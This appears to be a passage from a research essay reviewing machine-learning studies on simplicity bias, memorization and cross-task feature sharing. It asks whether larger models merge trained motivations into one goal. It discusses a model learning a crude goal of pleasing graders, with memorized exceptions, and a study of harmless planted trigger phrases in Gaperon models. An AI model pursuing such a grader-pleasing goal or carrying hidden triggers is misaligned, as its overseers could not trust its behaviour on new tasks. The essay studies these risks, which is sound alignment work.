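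But it doesn't show that the bias towards simplicity gets stronger with size. The main experiments on yes-or-no functions used a single network shape, with ten layers of 40 units. The image experiments in the 2023 preprint by Mingard and colleagues compared three depths, all with 200 units per layer. Greater depth and more widely spread initial parameters both made generalization worse, which Mingard and colleagues link to a weaker simplicity bias. If anything, this suggests that larger networks could be less biased towards simplicity, although the effect depends on an activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) that is less common today.

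Infinitely wide networks behave like a well-understood kind of statistical model that also generalizes well, so the simplicity bias probably survives as networks get wider. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that larger models seem to introduce an additional simplicity bias, but it makes this claim in a general discussion and doesn't test it across model sizes.

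Design choices can matter as much as size. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues build on evidence that networks' bias towards simple solutions comes from ReLU, a common activation function. They trained replacements for ReLU that favour more complex functions and found that these did better on several kinds of task, including some where networks usually rely on shortcuts. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that transformers have such an extreme simplicity bias that one can construct noisy datasets they fail to learn from.

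### A shortcut plus memorized exceptions

A network that can memorize exceptions may also keep a worse rule than it could if it had to do without memorizing them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Few of the men were blond, so gender was a *spurious* clue, meaning one that often goes with the right answer but isn't what the label describes. To stop networks from ignoring blond men, the researchers gave mistakes on rare groups more weight in training.

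The networks ranged in width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network's error rate on its worst group was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on new photographs. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had error rates above 60% on new photographs of their worst group, blond men, which is worse than guessing, even though their average error over all photographs was lower than the narrowest network's. Since they classified every blond man in the training set correctly, they must have relied on details that didn't carry over to other blond men.

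Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks learn whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorize. In their simulation, a clear but spurious signal matched the label in 90% of 3,000 examples, while the proper signal was always relevant but noisy. A rule based on the spurious signal leaves 300 examples to memorize. With the amount of noise they used, the best rule based on the proper signal gets about 16% of examples wrong, leaving about 480, so the spurious rule needs less memorization. A small network can't memorize the 300 exceptions, and because they carry extra weight, it does better with the proper signal.

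When the spurious signal matched the label only half the time, a model that followed it would have had 1,500 examples left to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues found that the largest models then did best even on the worst group. They got a similar result with the celebrity photographs by discarding data until all groups were the same size. Only 3.4% of the photographs remained, but a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on the full set. So larger networks relied more on the shortcut only when the training data made the exceptions easy to memorize.

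For motivations, the equivalent would be one crude goal plus stored exceptions. In the 100-task example, suppose that "produce what graders tend to like" takes 2,000 bits to represent, compared with 5,000 for the better shared goal. It gives the right behaviour on 90 tasks, at 50 bits each to apply, and the other ten need separate 300-bit rules. The total is

2,000 + 90 × 50 + 10 × 300 = 9,500 bits

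which is slightly less than the 10,000 bits for the better goal. With more than 12 exceptions, the better goal would be shorter.

A model like this would have merged most of its motivations, but into the wrong goal. It would behave well on all 100 training tasks but apply the crude goal to new tasks that resemble the exceptions. Spare capacity can therefore help a crude goal survive training, because the model has room to learn the cases where that goal fails as exceptions. Having more capacity doesn't necessarily keep motivations separate.

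The comparison with motivations is only an analogy. In the original result, size made the shortcut worse when rare groups got extra weight in training, but without that weight, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied training without the extra weight in a mathematical model. They proved that adding parameters has the same effect as changing the strength of a penalty on large parameter values. The penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data also leaves the trained model partly dependent on the spurious feature. Size matters in their model only through this effective penalty, so an engineer could in principle offset the effect of size.

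More recent experiments confirm that networks still learn shortcuts, but do not settle how this depends on network size. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that networks given standard training exploit strong shortcuts, though less when the shortcut is complicated, as gender is in photographs. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that training in larger steps makes networks both more compressible and less dependent on shortcuts, so a more compressible network does not always rely more on shortcuts.

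### How much information larger language models take in

Language models never fit all their pretraining text, so *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated how much information the models take in. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers released its training text and many versions saved during training, so the researchers could pick versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

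Their method compares a model during training with the finished model. Suppose encoding a token takes 5 bits using the model's predictions when it first reaches that token, and 3 bits using the finished model's predictions. The 2-bit difference counts towards what the model has learned. Adding up these differences over the training text gives an approximate upper limit on the information in the model, however many parameters it has.

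For a model with N parameters, the limit was about 600,000 × √N bits. A model a hundred times larger therefore has only ten times the limit on total information, and a tenth of the limit per parameter.

| Parameters | Limit on total information | Limit per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 19 billion bits | 19 bits |
| 10 billion | 60 billion bits | 6 bits |
| 100 billion | 190 billion bits | 1.9 bits |
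| 1 trillion | 600 billion bits | 0.6 bits |

Only the last two rows are informative, and both are extrapolations. Finzi and colleagues could store most of the models at 4 bits per parameter with little loss of accuracy, so a limit of 6 or 19 bits per parameter adds no information. The limit drops below 4 bits only at about 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is larger than any model they tested. The square-root relationship is also approximate. Given the uncertainty in their fit, a hundredfold increase in model size could raise the total limit by a factor of 6 to 16.

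The paper also gives some separate evidence that larger models are more compressible. Larger models lost less accuracy when every parameter was stored at 4 bits. The effect was small with the paper's compression method, but other researchers found a larger one with better methods. The paper also derives a limit on how much worse a model can do on new text than on its training text, and this limit tightens as models grow. It infers from the shape of the training curve that models take in very little information, but it can't explain why.

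If the trend holds, large models may have more spare capacity after pretraining than the amount of text suggests. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter would take in at most 1.9 bits per parameter, about half of the measured capacity of 3.6. But developers now often train on many more tokens per parameter, which raises that maximum.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects compression with the earlier work on random parameters. It shows that a network can be described with a code that gives a function a short description if a large share of all possible parameter settings computes nearly the same function. If one setting in 1,024 does, the description takes 10 bits. The length of this code depends on λ, the complexity measure from singular learning theory. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, estimates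 of λ closely tracked how far the researchers could compress the model before its loss rose too much.

This supports using compression to measure complexity, but it doesn't make models of different sizes easy to compare. A function's description length depends on the set of possible parameter settings, which differs between small and large networks, so the same function could take 10 bits to describe in one and more or fewer in the other.

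### Which kind of simplicity matters for goals

"Larger models are simpler" could refer to the total number of bits in a model, the number of bits per parameter, or the complexity of the function the model computes. These can change in different directions. If Finzi and colleagues' limits reflect what models actually store, a model with 100 billion parameters contains more bits in total than one with 1 billion, but fewer bits per parameter. The larger model probably also computes a more complex function, because it stores more facts. In Belkin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the data stayed the same, and a model with more parameters computed a smoother function.

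Total bits also combine different kinds of information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) separates the structure that a learner with limited computing power can find in data from the content it can't predict. A memorized phone number and a rule of grammar may take the same number of bits, but only the rule helps with new sentences. A larger model could take in more bits because it finds more structure or because it memorizes more details.

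The argument about goals depends only on the complexity of the part of the function that determines what the model aims for, given everything else it knows. Total bits are much too coarse to detect changes in that part, because the saving from a shared goal in the 100-task example is a negligible share of a large model's total. A growing model could add billions of bits of facts while its motivations merged, or store its facts more efficiently while keeping a hundred separate motivations. Bits per parameter have the same problem, and they can also fall just because the number of parameters rises.

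Measuring the right function is also difficult. Mingard and colleagues could record a network's answer to every possible input because there were only 128. Nobody can do that for a language model, so researchers have to choose which inputs to test. Any measure based only on the 100 training tasks could assign the same complexity to separate rules and a shared goal. To tell them apart, researchers have to test networks of different sizes on tasks outside their training data.

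## Does a larger model memorize tasks or learn the general method in context?

Experiments on *in-context learning* provide such a test. In-context learning means working out a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Researchers train a small network on a fixed set of tasks, then give it prompts from tasks outside the set. A network that has memorized the training tasks will do badly on the new ones, while a network that has learned the general method will do about as well as it did on the training tasks. Researchers can also vary the number of training tasks and the size of the network separately, which is almost impossible with commercial models.

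### Two ways to predict the next ball

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) bases one version of this test on a classic probability problem. An urn contains balls of several colours in fixed proportions. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, and the network has to predict each colour from the previous ones. The researchers randomly generated between 4 and 4,096 urns and drew each training sequence from one of them.

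They compared the network with two ideal strategies. The *memorizing predictor* has a table of all the training urns. It works out how likely each urn is to have produced the draws so far, then averages the urns' colour proportions, giving likelier urns more weight. The *generalizing predictor* uses only the draws so far. It adds one to each colour's count and predicts in proportion to the results.

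Suppose there are two colours and only two training urns, one 20% red and the other 80% red. After four reds and a blue, the 80% urn is 64 times as likely as the other, so the memorizing predictor gives another red a 79% chance. The generalizing predictor gives another red a chance of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%. If the balls did come from the 80% urn, the memorizing predictor is closer to the true chance.

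Now suppose the balls come from a new urn that is half red, and 52 of the first 100 are red. The four extra reds make the 80% urn 256 times as likely as the 20% urn, so the memorizing predictor gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. The generalizing predictor gives it a 52% chance.

The memorizing predictor therefore does better on the training tasks but can be badly wrong on new ones. It also has a longer description, because its table grows with every urn, while the program for counting colours stays the same length. In the 100-task example, the memorizing predictor corresponds to the separate rules and the generalizing predictor to the shared goal.

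Wurgaft and colleagues found the same two strategies in two other settings. In linear regression, each task is a hidden set of coefficients. The prompt gives pairs of inputs and outputs, and the network predicts the output for a new input. It can either identify the training task that best fits the pairs or fit new coefficients to them. In classification, the prompt shows several labeled items, then a distorted copy of one of them without its label. The network can either use the label it learned for that item in training, without using the rest of the prompt, or copy the label of the most similar item in the prompt.

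### Thresholds in the number of tasks

In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. Earlier researchers had found this switch and called the point where it occurs the *task-diversity threshold*. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Kirsch and colleagues first demonstrated the switch in 2022 using images of digits with rearranged pixels, and Raventós and colleagues made it widely known in 2023 using linear regression.

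A network trained on an intermediate number of tasks first learns the general method and then, after more training on the same tasks, starts to memorize them, which is the reverse of grokking. It gets worse at new tasks even as its training loss keeps falling.

Raventós and colleagues claimed that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because the claim was based only on the distance between the network's predictions and those of the generalizing predictor. That distance does shrink, but with 256 or 512 regression tasks, the distance to the memorizing predictor shrank faster. The network therefore moved towards memorization, in relative terms, throughout its 100,000 training steps. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold depends on how long training lasts, although the switch to memorization could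 take too long to matter in practice.

### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns by treating training as a contest between the two predictors. In their formula, the log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (M^β − G^β)

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalizing predictor's loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. M and G are the description lengths of the memorizing and generalizing predictors in bits. To estimate them, the researchers compressed each predictor's program, along with any table it needed, using four standard file compressors and kept the smallest result. The network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. Log odds of 0 give the predictors equal weight, and log odds of 3 give the memorizing predictor 95% of the weight.

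The first term grows during training, while the second stays fixed. Early on, the second term is larger, which favours the shorter method. Later, the memorizing predictor's lower loss outweighs its length. Adding tasks delays the switch to memorizing because the table gets longer and because ΔL shrinks, since a large set of urns covers most of the possibilities. The researchers studied the switch using runs of 100,000 steps for up to 128 urns, 2 million steps for 256, and 10 million for 512.

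The formula resembles two-part compression and differs mainly in its exponents. A positive α means that a network learns less from each step as training continues. β determines how much description length matters. At β = 1, every bit counts in full, as it would for an ideal compressor.

The researchers fitted only three numbers in the formula, α, β and γ, for each of 72 conditions. The conditions varied in network width, prompt length and task complexity, and each included 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. The researchers fitted the formula on 80% of the combinations of task number and training time and tested it on the rest. The formula doesn't use the networks' parameters, but it predicted their outputs closely. R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) averaged 0.97 in regression, rank correlation averaged 0.97 with urns, and agreement averaged 0.92 in classification.

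This is strong evidence that these networks trade loss against complexity, but not as an ideal compressor would. Without the exponent β, the formula penalized complexity much more heavily than the networks did. The estimated program lengths are also imperfect. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers had to multiply the length of the generalizing predictor's program by five to get a good fit. Copying a label from the prompt takes very little code, but it may be harder for a Transformer to learn than you'd expect from such a short program.

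### Wider networks memorize more

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the networks' MLP layers, which process each position in the sequence separately. Wider networks memorized more, and at a given amount of training, they needed more tasks before they switched to the general method. In the fitted formula, β fell exponentially as width increased, and the researchers suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less.

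A small drop in β can have a very large effect. The table below applies the formula to the 100-task example, leaving out the constant ln 2 and using illustrative values of 0.5 for α, 1 for γ and 0.1 for ΔL.

| β | Penalty on separate rules | Penalty on shared goal | Gap | Training steps before the rules win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40 billion |
| 0.5 | 173 | 100 | 73 | About 540,000 |
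| 0.25 | 13 | 10 | 3 | About 1,000 |

The shared goal starts with an advantage in every row, but the advantage varies widely in size. A gap of 73 bits gives the shared goal initial odds of about 10²² to 1, while a gap of 3 bits gives it about 9 to 1. If the separate rules fit the training data even slightly better, they can overcome the smaller advantage almost immediately.

This is the most direct experimental support for the spare-capacity view. However, a lower β doesn't necessarily mean that a wider network has a weaker preference for short descriptions. A narrow network may have no room for the table, and since the formula has no term for capacity, fitting it to such a network could produce a higher β to account for the lack of room.

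Rough arithmetic suggests that some of the networks were too small to memorize every urn. The paper lists MLP widths of 32, 256 and 512. The urn networks have a single layer, so their MLPs contain about 4,000 parameters at the narrowest width and 66,000 at the widest. At 0.8 bits per parameter, which Song and Ye measured in very small Transformers, these MLPs could store about 3,300 and 52,000 bits. An eight-colour urn takes seven numbers to describe, or 35 bits at 5 bits each. The narrowest MLP could therefore store roughly 90 urns and the widest 1,500, but the experiments used up to 4,096.

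The two explanations lead to different predictions for large models. If the narrow networks memorized less because they lacked capacity, extra width should stop mattering once a network can memorize every task. If width weakens the preference itself, the pressure towards a shared method should keep falling as networks grow. But if the exponential trend continued indefinitely, it would remove the preference altogether, because every description gets the same penalty as β approaches 0. That would be hard to reconcile with the evidence that simplicity bias survives in very wide networks.

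### A race and a ceiling

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, came closer to separating capacity from other causes. They trained two-layer Transformers on sequences generated by *Markov chains*, processes in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, so a table of 100 probabilities describes it. They varied the number of chains used in training and found two thresholds.

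| Number of training chains | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorizes the chains without learning the full general method |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | Learns the general method, then replaces it with memorization |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps the general method however long training lasts |

The lower threshold arises because two circuits compete during training, one that memorizes the chains and one that carries out the general method. The general method relies on an *induction head*, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up what came next. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, whereas memorization takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit develops faster gets more of the training signal, and the other stalls. Near the threshold, some networks memorized and others learned the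 general method, even though they differed only in their random starting values.

Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network learned each circuit. Slowing down learning of the general method, without changing what the network could represent, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain sped up memorization and raised the threshold tenfold.

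The network's capacity seems to set the upper threshold. To memorize, the network condenses the sequence into a *task vector*, a list of numbers that identifies the chain, and a later MLP layer converts this into the chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network's predictions followed the second chain. In their simplified model of this circuit, the threshold rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, and removing one layer from the part that decodes the vector cut the threshold tenfold.

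The researchers extrapolated the figure of 7,000 from how long networks took to start memorizing smaller numbers of chains, and a second method gave about 5,000. They also didn't vary the size of the full Transformer. Still, their account suggests that a larger network could eventually memorize many more tasks. The lower threshold might also rise, if Song and Ye are right that memorization speeds up more than generalization as networks grow. Both changes would favour memorization unless developers also added tasks.

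The memorizing network uses the same circuit to recognize every chain and look up its probabilities, so it is less fragmented than the phrase "separate rules" suggests. Its task vector works much like the pointer in Carlsmith's account of goals. In the simplified model, this circuit could also learn the general method if the task vector was long enough to hold all 100 probabilities and there were enough chains. With few chains, the circuit memorized them however long the vector was. Enough capacity made both solutions possible, and the number of tasks determined which one the network learned.

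*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) studies regression in a model simple enough to solve with equations. The model also memorizes when there are few tasks and generalizes when there are many. In the simplest version, without weight decay, it starts to generalize only after the number of tasks exceeds the number of parameters. Models for problems with more inputs needed more tasks to generalize. But because the number of parameters depends on the number of inputs, the larger models were used on harder problems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

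### A threshold that depth does not move

The experiments so far tested networks on new tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested them on tasks from outside the training range. Each regression task is a direction in space, or equivalently a point on a sphere. They trained Transformers on points within a certain angle of a fixed pole and tested them on points on the opposite side.

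The networks did well only inside the training region when it extended less than about 120° from the pole, but did well everywhere when it extended further. This threshold stayed at about 120° in networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers and when the researchers changed the number of dimensions. Adding noise to the outputs raised it to about 135°.

This result may not conflict with the finding that larger networks memorize more, because the two experiments measure different things. In the depth comparison, Goddard and colleagues used 2,048 training tasks, enough for networks to learn a method that worked on new tasks within the training region. The alternative to the fully general method was therefore a method specialized for that region, not memorization of individual tasks. A specialized method may not need much more capacity than a general one, in which case extra capacity would give it little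 advantage. The networks also differed only in depth, and the researchers varied the training region in steps of 15°, so they could have missed a small shift.

The required coverage was also high, since a region that extends 120° from the pole of a ten-dimensional sphere covers about 94% of its surface. Yet even networks trained on much smaller regions did better on the far side than an ideal predictor that assumed every task came from the training region. Some aspect of training led them towards a more general method than the data required.

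Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks and the size of the region the tasks came from together. With many tasks from a small region, networks handled new tasks from that region but failed on tasks from outside it. If the same applies to motivations, thousands of similar training environments might produce an aim that works only in environments like them.

### Analogies at middling widths

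*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, by Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), reports a more complicated effect of size. Its main experiments test whether a network can carry a structure over from one set of facts to another, using facts stored in its parameters instead of examples in a prompt. The network learns about two groups of ten made-up entities, in which every relationship in the first group has a match in the second. It sees most of the pairs of corresponding entities during training and then has to work out the rest, as someone might match the sun in the solar system to the nucleus of an atom.

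Networks with a width of 64 almost never learned to recognize that two domains share a structure. Networks with widths of 128 and 256 were more likely to succeed, but the task became harder again at a width of 512. Combining two known facts to reach a third got steadily easier as networks grew. A larger network can therefore be better at chaining facts together without being better at recognizing shared structure.

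The drop at a width of 512 may come from the training settings. Deeper networks also did worse at first, but they performed well once Minegishi and colleagues tried other learning rates. The researchers warn that the original result for depth can reflect their tuning. Analogical reasoning was very sensitive to settings in general. Moderate weight decay made it appear sooner, while strong weight decay prevented it. A fair comparison would tune the settings separately for each size.

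### Less working memory, more general features

A model can also run short of space while reading a prompt. A standard Transformer can look back at every earlier token, but a *recurrent* model carries forward only a fixed-size summary of what it has read, so it can't keep everything. *When Less Memory Helps* (Park and Yang, 2026) compared a recurrent design called RWKV-7 with a Transformer that had the same number of parameters.

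The researchers showed each model some of the pixels of a handwritten digit, in random order, and trained it only to recall pixels it had seen, a task that simple copying solves perfectly. They then tested the models on pixels they had not seen. The Transformer scored 50%, no better than chance, because it predicted blank background everywhere. The recurrent model scored 86% and could draw most of the missing digit. When the researchers replaced its prompt with pixels from a different digit, its score on the original fell to 64%, so it was using the particular digit and not just an average of all digits.

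Limiting a Transformer's memory had a similar effect. In a task with letter-shaped patterns, a separate letter-recognition network identified 85% of the reconstructions from a Transformer that could keep only 288 tokens, compared with 38% from one with full memory. But a small memory was not enough by itself. When the recurrent model got a precise hint about which pixel it would have to recall, it didn't learn the letters even with the smallest memory, presumably because it could keep the relevant pixels and ignore the rest.

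These experiments support the budget argument, because with the same data and the same loss, a model that can't store everything learns the structure that the examples share. However, they limit working memory, not the number of parameters. A Transformer with more parameters can still look back at its whole prompt, so the result doesn't predict what happens as models grow. Park and Yang describe it as showing that the effect can exist, not as a universal principle. The digit comparison also used only one training run for each design.

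### From urns to motivations

The widest urn network is only about one ten-thousandth the size of a model with a billion parameters. The urn networks also trained on the same urns repeatedly, which gave them time to shift from the general method to memorization. Language models see a far wider range of tasks in pretraining, with much less repetition. Reinforcement learning on a limited set of problems, with many attempts at each, is more like the urn training.

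Wurgaft and colleagues also chose settings in which two strategies explain nearly everything a network does. A language model has many more options, including a crude general method with stored exceptions. If β is lower in larger models, they should more readily adopt any longer description that fits the data better. That description could be a table of separate rules or a more accurate version of a shared goal. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the ability to move past simple solutions is probably useful in realistic training.

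All of these tasks have the same goal, accurate prediction, and only the method varies. The nearest equivalent for motivations might be an assistant that either works out from the prompt what the user wants or recognizes a familiar type of task and acts on a motive stored for it. In the urn experiments, the model eventually relies on the table because the table predicts the training sequences better. A stored motive would have that advantage only if it earned more reward than the shared goal. If both earned full reward, ΔL would be zero and no amount of training would favour the stored motives. Even at β = 0.25, the odds would stay at about 9 to 1 in favour of the shared goal.

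## Do larger models share more between tasks, or keep them apart?

The in-context experiments trained each network on one kind of task, but a language model learns grammar, arithmetic, translation and thousands of other skills in the same parameters. A larger network could give each skill more parameters of its own, or it could learn more of what the skills have in common and reuse it across them. Experiments on skills test whether larger networks develop separate mechanisms or shared ones, though they don't measure motivations.

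### Rare tasks need a wide network

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied why larger models learn tasks that smaller ones never learn. They trained small networks on 32 tasks at once. In each task, the right output depends on several *features*, which are particular combinations of the input numbers. A network of width N first condenses its input into N numbers, then has to compute the output for every task from them. Each feature the network keeps takes up one of these numbers.

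Features differ in strength, meaning how much error a network avoids by having them, and tasks differ in how often they appear in the training data. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest *utility*:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose there are two tasks. The common one makes up 95% of the training data and the rare one 5%, and in both tasks the features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. As the network gets wider, it adds features in this order:

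| Width | Feature added | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.24 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.11 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 uses all its space for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. At width 5, error on the rare task drops by 61%, while error on the common task doesn't change. The rare task gets its second feature at width 10 and its third at width 16.

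The narrow network could learn the rare task if it trained on nothing else. It fails because the common task's fourth feature, though weak, comes up so often that learning it reduces total error more than learning the rare task would. Whether a network learns the rare task depends on the mixture of training data as well as on width. If the rare task made up slightly more than 20% of the data, a network of width 2 would learn its first feature.

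Huang and colleagues also explain how this happens during training. Examples of the common task change the network only to the extent that it still gets them wrong. A narrow network never learns all of the common task's features, so these examples keep changing it and overwrite what it has just learned about the rare task. A wide network learns the common task well enough that these changes become small, so what it learns about the rare task can build up.

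To test this, the researchers held back the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then presented all the missing examples in one batch, so the total number of rare examples stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost nearly all of it before the next. Wide networks kept much more and improved from batch to batch.

### The same pattern in language models

The researchers then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added two artificial tasks to the text, putting arbitrary tokens in order and doing modular addition. The frequency of these tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

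Larger models learned the tasks even when they appeared much less often in training. They also got the right answers for pairs of tokens that were not in the training data, so they had learned the rule and not just the examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that memory helped, because a model that remembers a few examples until the next ones arrive can eventually work out what they have in common. If so, better memory for individual examples can lead to a general method, whereas in the urn experiments the wider networks' tables replaced a general method.

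The researchers also measured interference in the neurons most involved in the ordering task. They compared the direction in which the task's examples would change these neurons with the direction in which ordinary text changed them. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated directions. In the model with 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it averaged less than 0.0001 and varied much less. Ordinary text therefore hardly disturbed what the larger model had learned about the task.

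This is good evidence that larger models can keep a rare skill separate from everything else. It suggests that a large model could also keep a motive that earned reward in only a tiny fraction of its training, while a small model would lose it.

However, the experiments can't show that larger models keep tasks apart even when merging them would help. The researchers gave the 32 toy tasks no features in common, to make the mathematics tractable, so a network gains nothing by merging them. The tasks added to the OLMo models used randomly chosen tokens, so they also had little connection to the surrounding text. The narrow toy networks aren't more unified than the wide ones either. They fail at the rare task rather than handling it with a mechanism from the common task.

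### Two triggers and one detector

Languages are a better test of sharing because they use different words for many of the same ideas. To look for shared parts, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large set of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They call these patterns features too, although here a feature might correspond to something like "plural noun".

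*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Gaperon's developers had planted two harmless triggers in the training data. One Latin-sounding phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers looked for features that reliably detected each trigger and checked whether any detected both.

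In the model with 1 billion parameters, the two triggers shared no features in any of the 10 layers compared. In the model with 8 billion, they shared some in 13 of 27 layers. The average overlap was 0.37, on a scale from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (all the same features). If each trigger had ten features, that would mean they shared about five.

The two triggers do similar jobs, so a model could detect both with one mechanism and select the language with another. Antoun and colleagues think the larger model does roughly this, with a shared detector and separate routes to French and German. They also suggest that this model may have enough capacity to represent detection, routing and output separately. If so, the extra capacity would make sharing easier, because a model can reuse one step only if it represents that step separately from the others.

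This comparison covers only two models. The 1-billion-parameter model may also have had a shared detector that the tool missed, because shared features may be harder for a sparse autoencoder to pick out in a small model that packs several functions into the same activity. The researchers tried a 24-billion-parameter model too, but their autoencoders didn't train reliably on it.

### Shared features across languages

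Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) similarly reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller Anthropic model. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness become active. They lead to a feature for largeness, and the model translates the result into the language of the question.

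Anthropic's researchers measured sharing between languages by translating paragraphs into French and Chinese and counting how many features were active for both versions. Sharing was highest in the middle layers and low at the beginning and end, where the model handles the words of a particular language. The larger model shared more features than the smaller one, especially between languages with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese. These languages have few surface similarities, so the larger model may have been better at finding similarities in meaning. But the two models could also differ in their training data, and the comparison can't separate the effect of training data from the effect of size.

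Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They looked for neurons whose removal noticeably changed a model's output, then separated those that mattered in all six languages tested from those that mattered only in particular languages. Newer models had a higher ratio of shared to language-specific neurons. In recent models, switching off the shared neurons did far more damage than switching off the language-specific ones.

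The increase in sharing was between generations of models of similar size, such as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, so parameter count can't explain it. Better or more varied training data is a more likely cause. Another result in the study does suggest that size has an effect. In three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the importance of the shared neurons rose with size, from low to medium to high. The trend towards more sharing in newer models doesn't explain this, because the two smaller models were released later than the largest. Still, three models from different releases are weak evidence.

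### No single trend with size

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) covers more model sizes and gives a less clear-cut answer. It examines how models make a verb agree with its subject, as in "I speak" and "she speaks". The researchers ran a model on a prompt with one subject and recorded the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. They then inserted these outputs, one head at a time, into a run with a different subject, to see which heads pushed the model towards the verb form for the first subject. This identified the important heads for each language.

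Across 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59, so the models used many of the same heads for different languages. To test the effect of size, the researchers compared five BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, three Qwen2 models and two Gemma 2 models. The maps for different languages became more similar with size in some model families, but in others the similarity levelled off or changed little. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect.

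More training had a clearer effect than more parameters. In a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, similarity generally rose between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps. Grammar also mattered. Languages such as Swedish and Chinese, whose verbs don't change with the subject in these tests, had much less in common with the other 24. English became more like those 24 when the subject was "he" or "she", which changes the English verb. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on whether two languages need the same operation.

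Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five models solve the same school maths problems in six languages and measured what share of the active features any two languages had in common. This share could differ greatly between models of nearly the same size.

| Model | Parameters | Features shared between languages |
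|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | From 11–15% in the earliest layers tested to 50–62% in the latest |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | Almost the same as the smaller Qwen3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 4–6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 87–96% |

More than doubling the size of Qwen3 made little difference, while the two 4-billion-parameter models differed widely. The researchers suggest that architecture matters more than scale, although the models also differ in their training data.

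They also found that features can look similar across languages without being interchangeable. When they trained the autoencoders to find features that were more alike across languages, the measured similarity rose in nearly every layer. But swapping the values of shared features between languages often disrupted the model's output at least as much as before, and in Gemma it disrupted the output more. Counts of shared features may therefore overstate how much of a mechanism two languages have in common.

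Among these studies, the ones that found clearly more sharing in larger models compared only two or three models, and the one that compared the most sizes found no single trend. Larger models may share more between tasks on average, but the effect is small enough for differences in architecture, training time or choice of task to hide it.

### Saving space may not be the reason

The obvious reason to share is to save space, and Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* that this applies to grammatical concepts such as "plural". In two 8-billion-parameter models, they identified the 32 most influential features for each grammatical concept in each language. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the studied languages that have grammatical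 gender.

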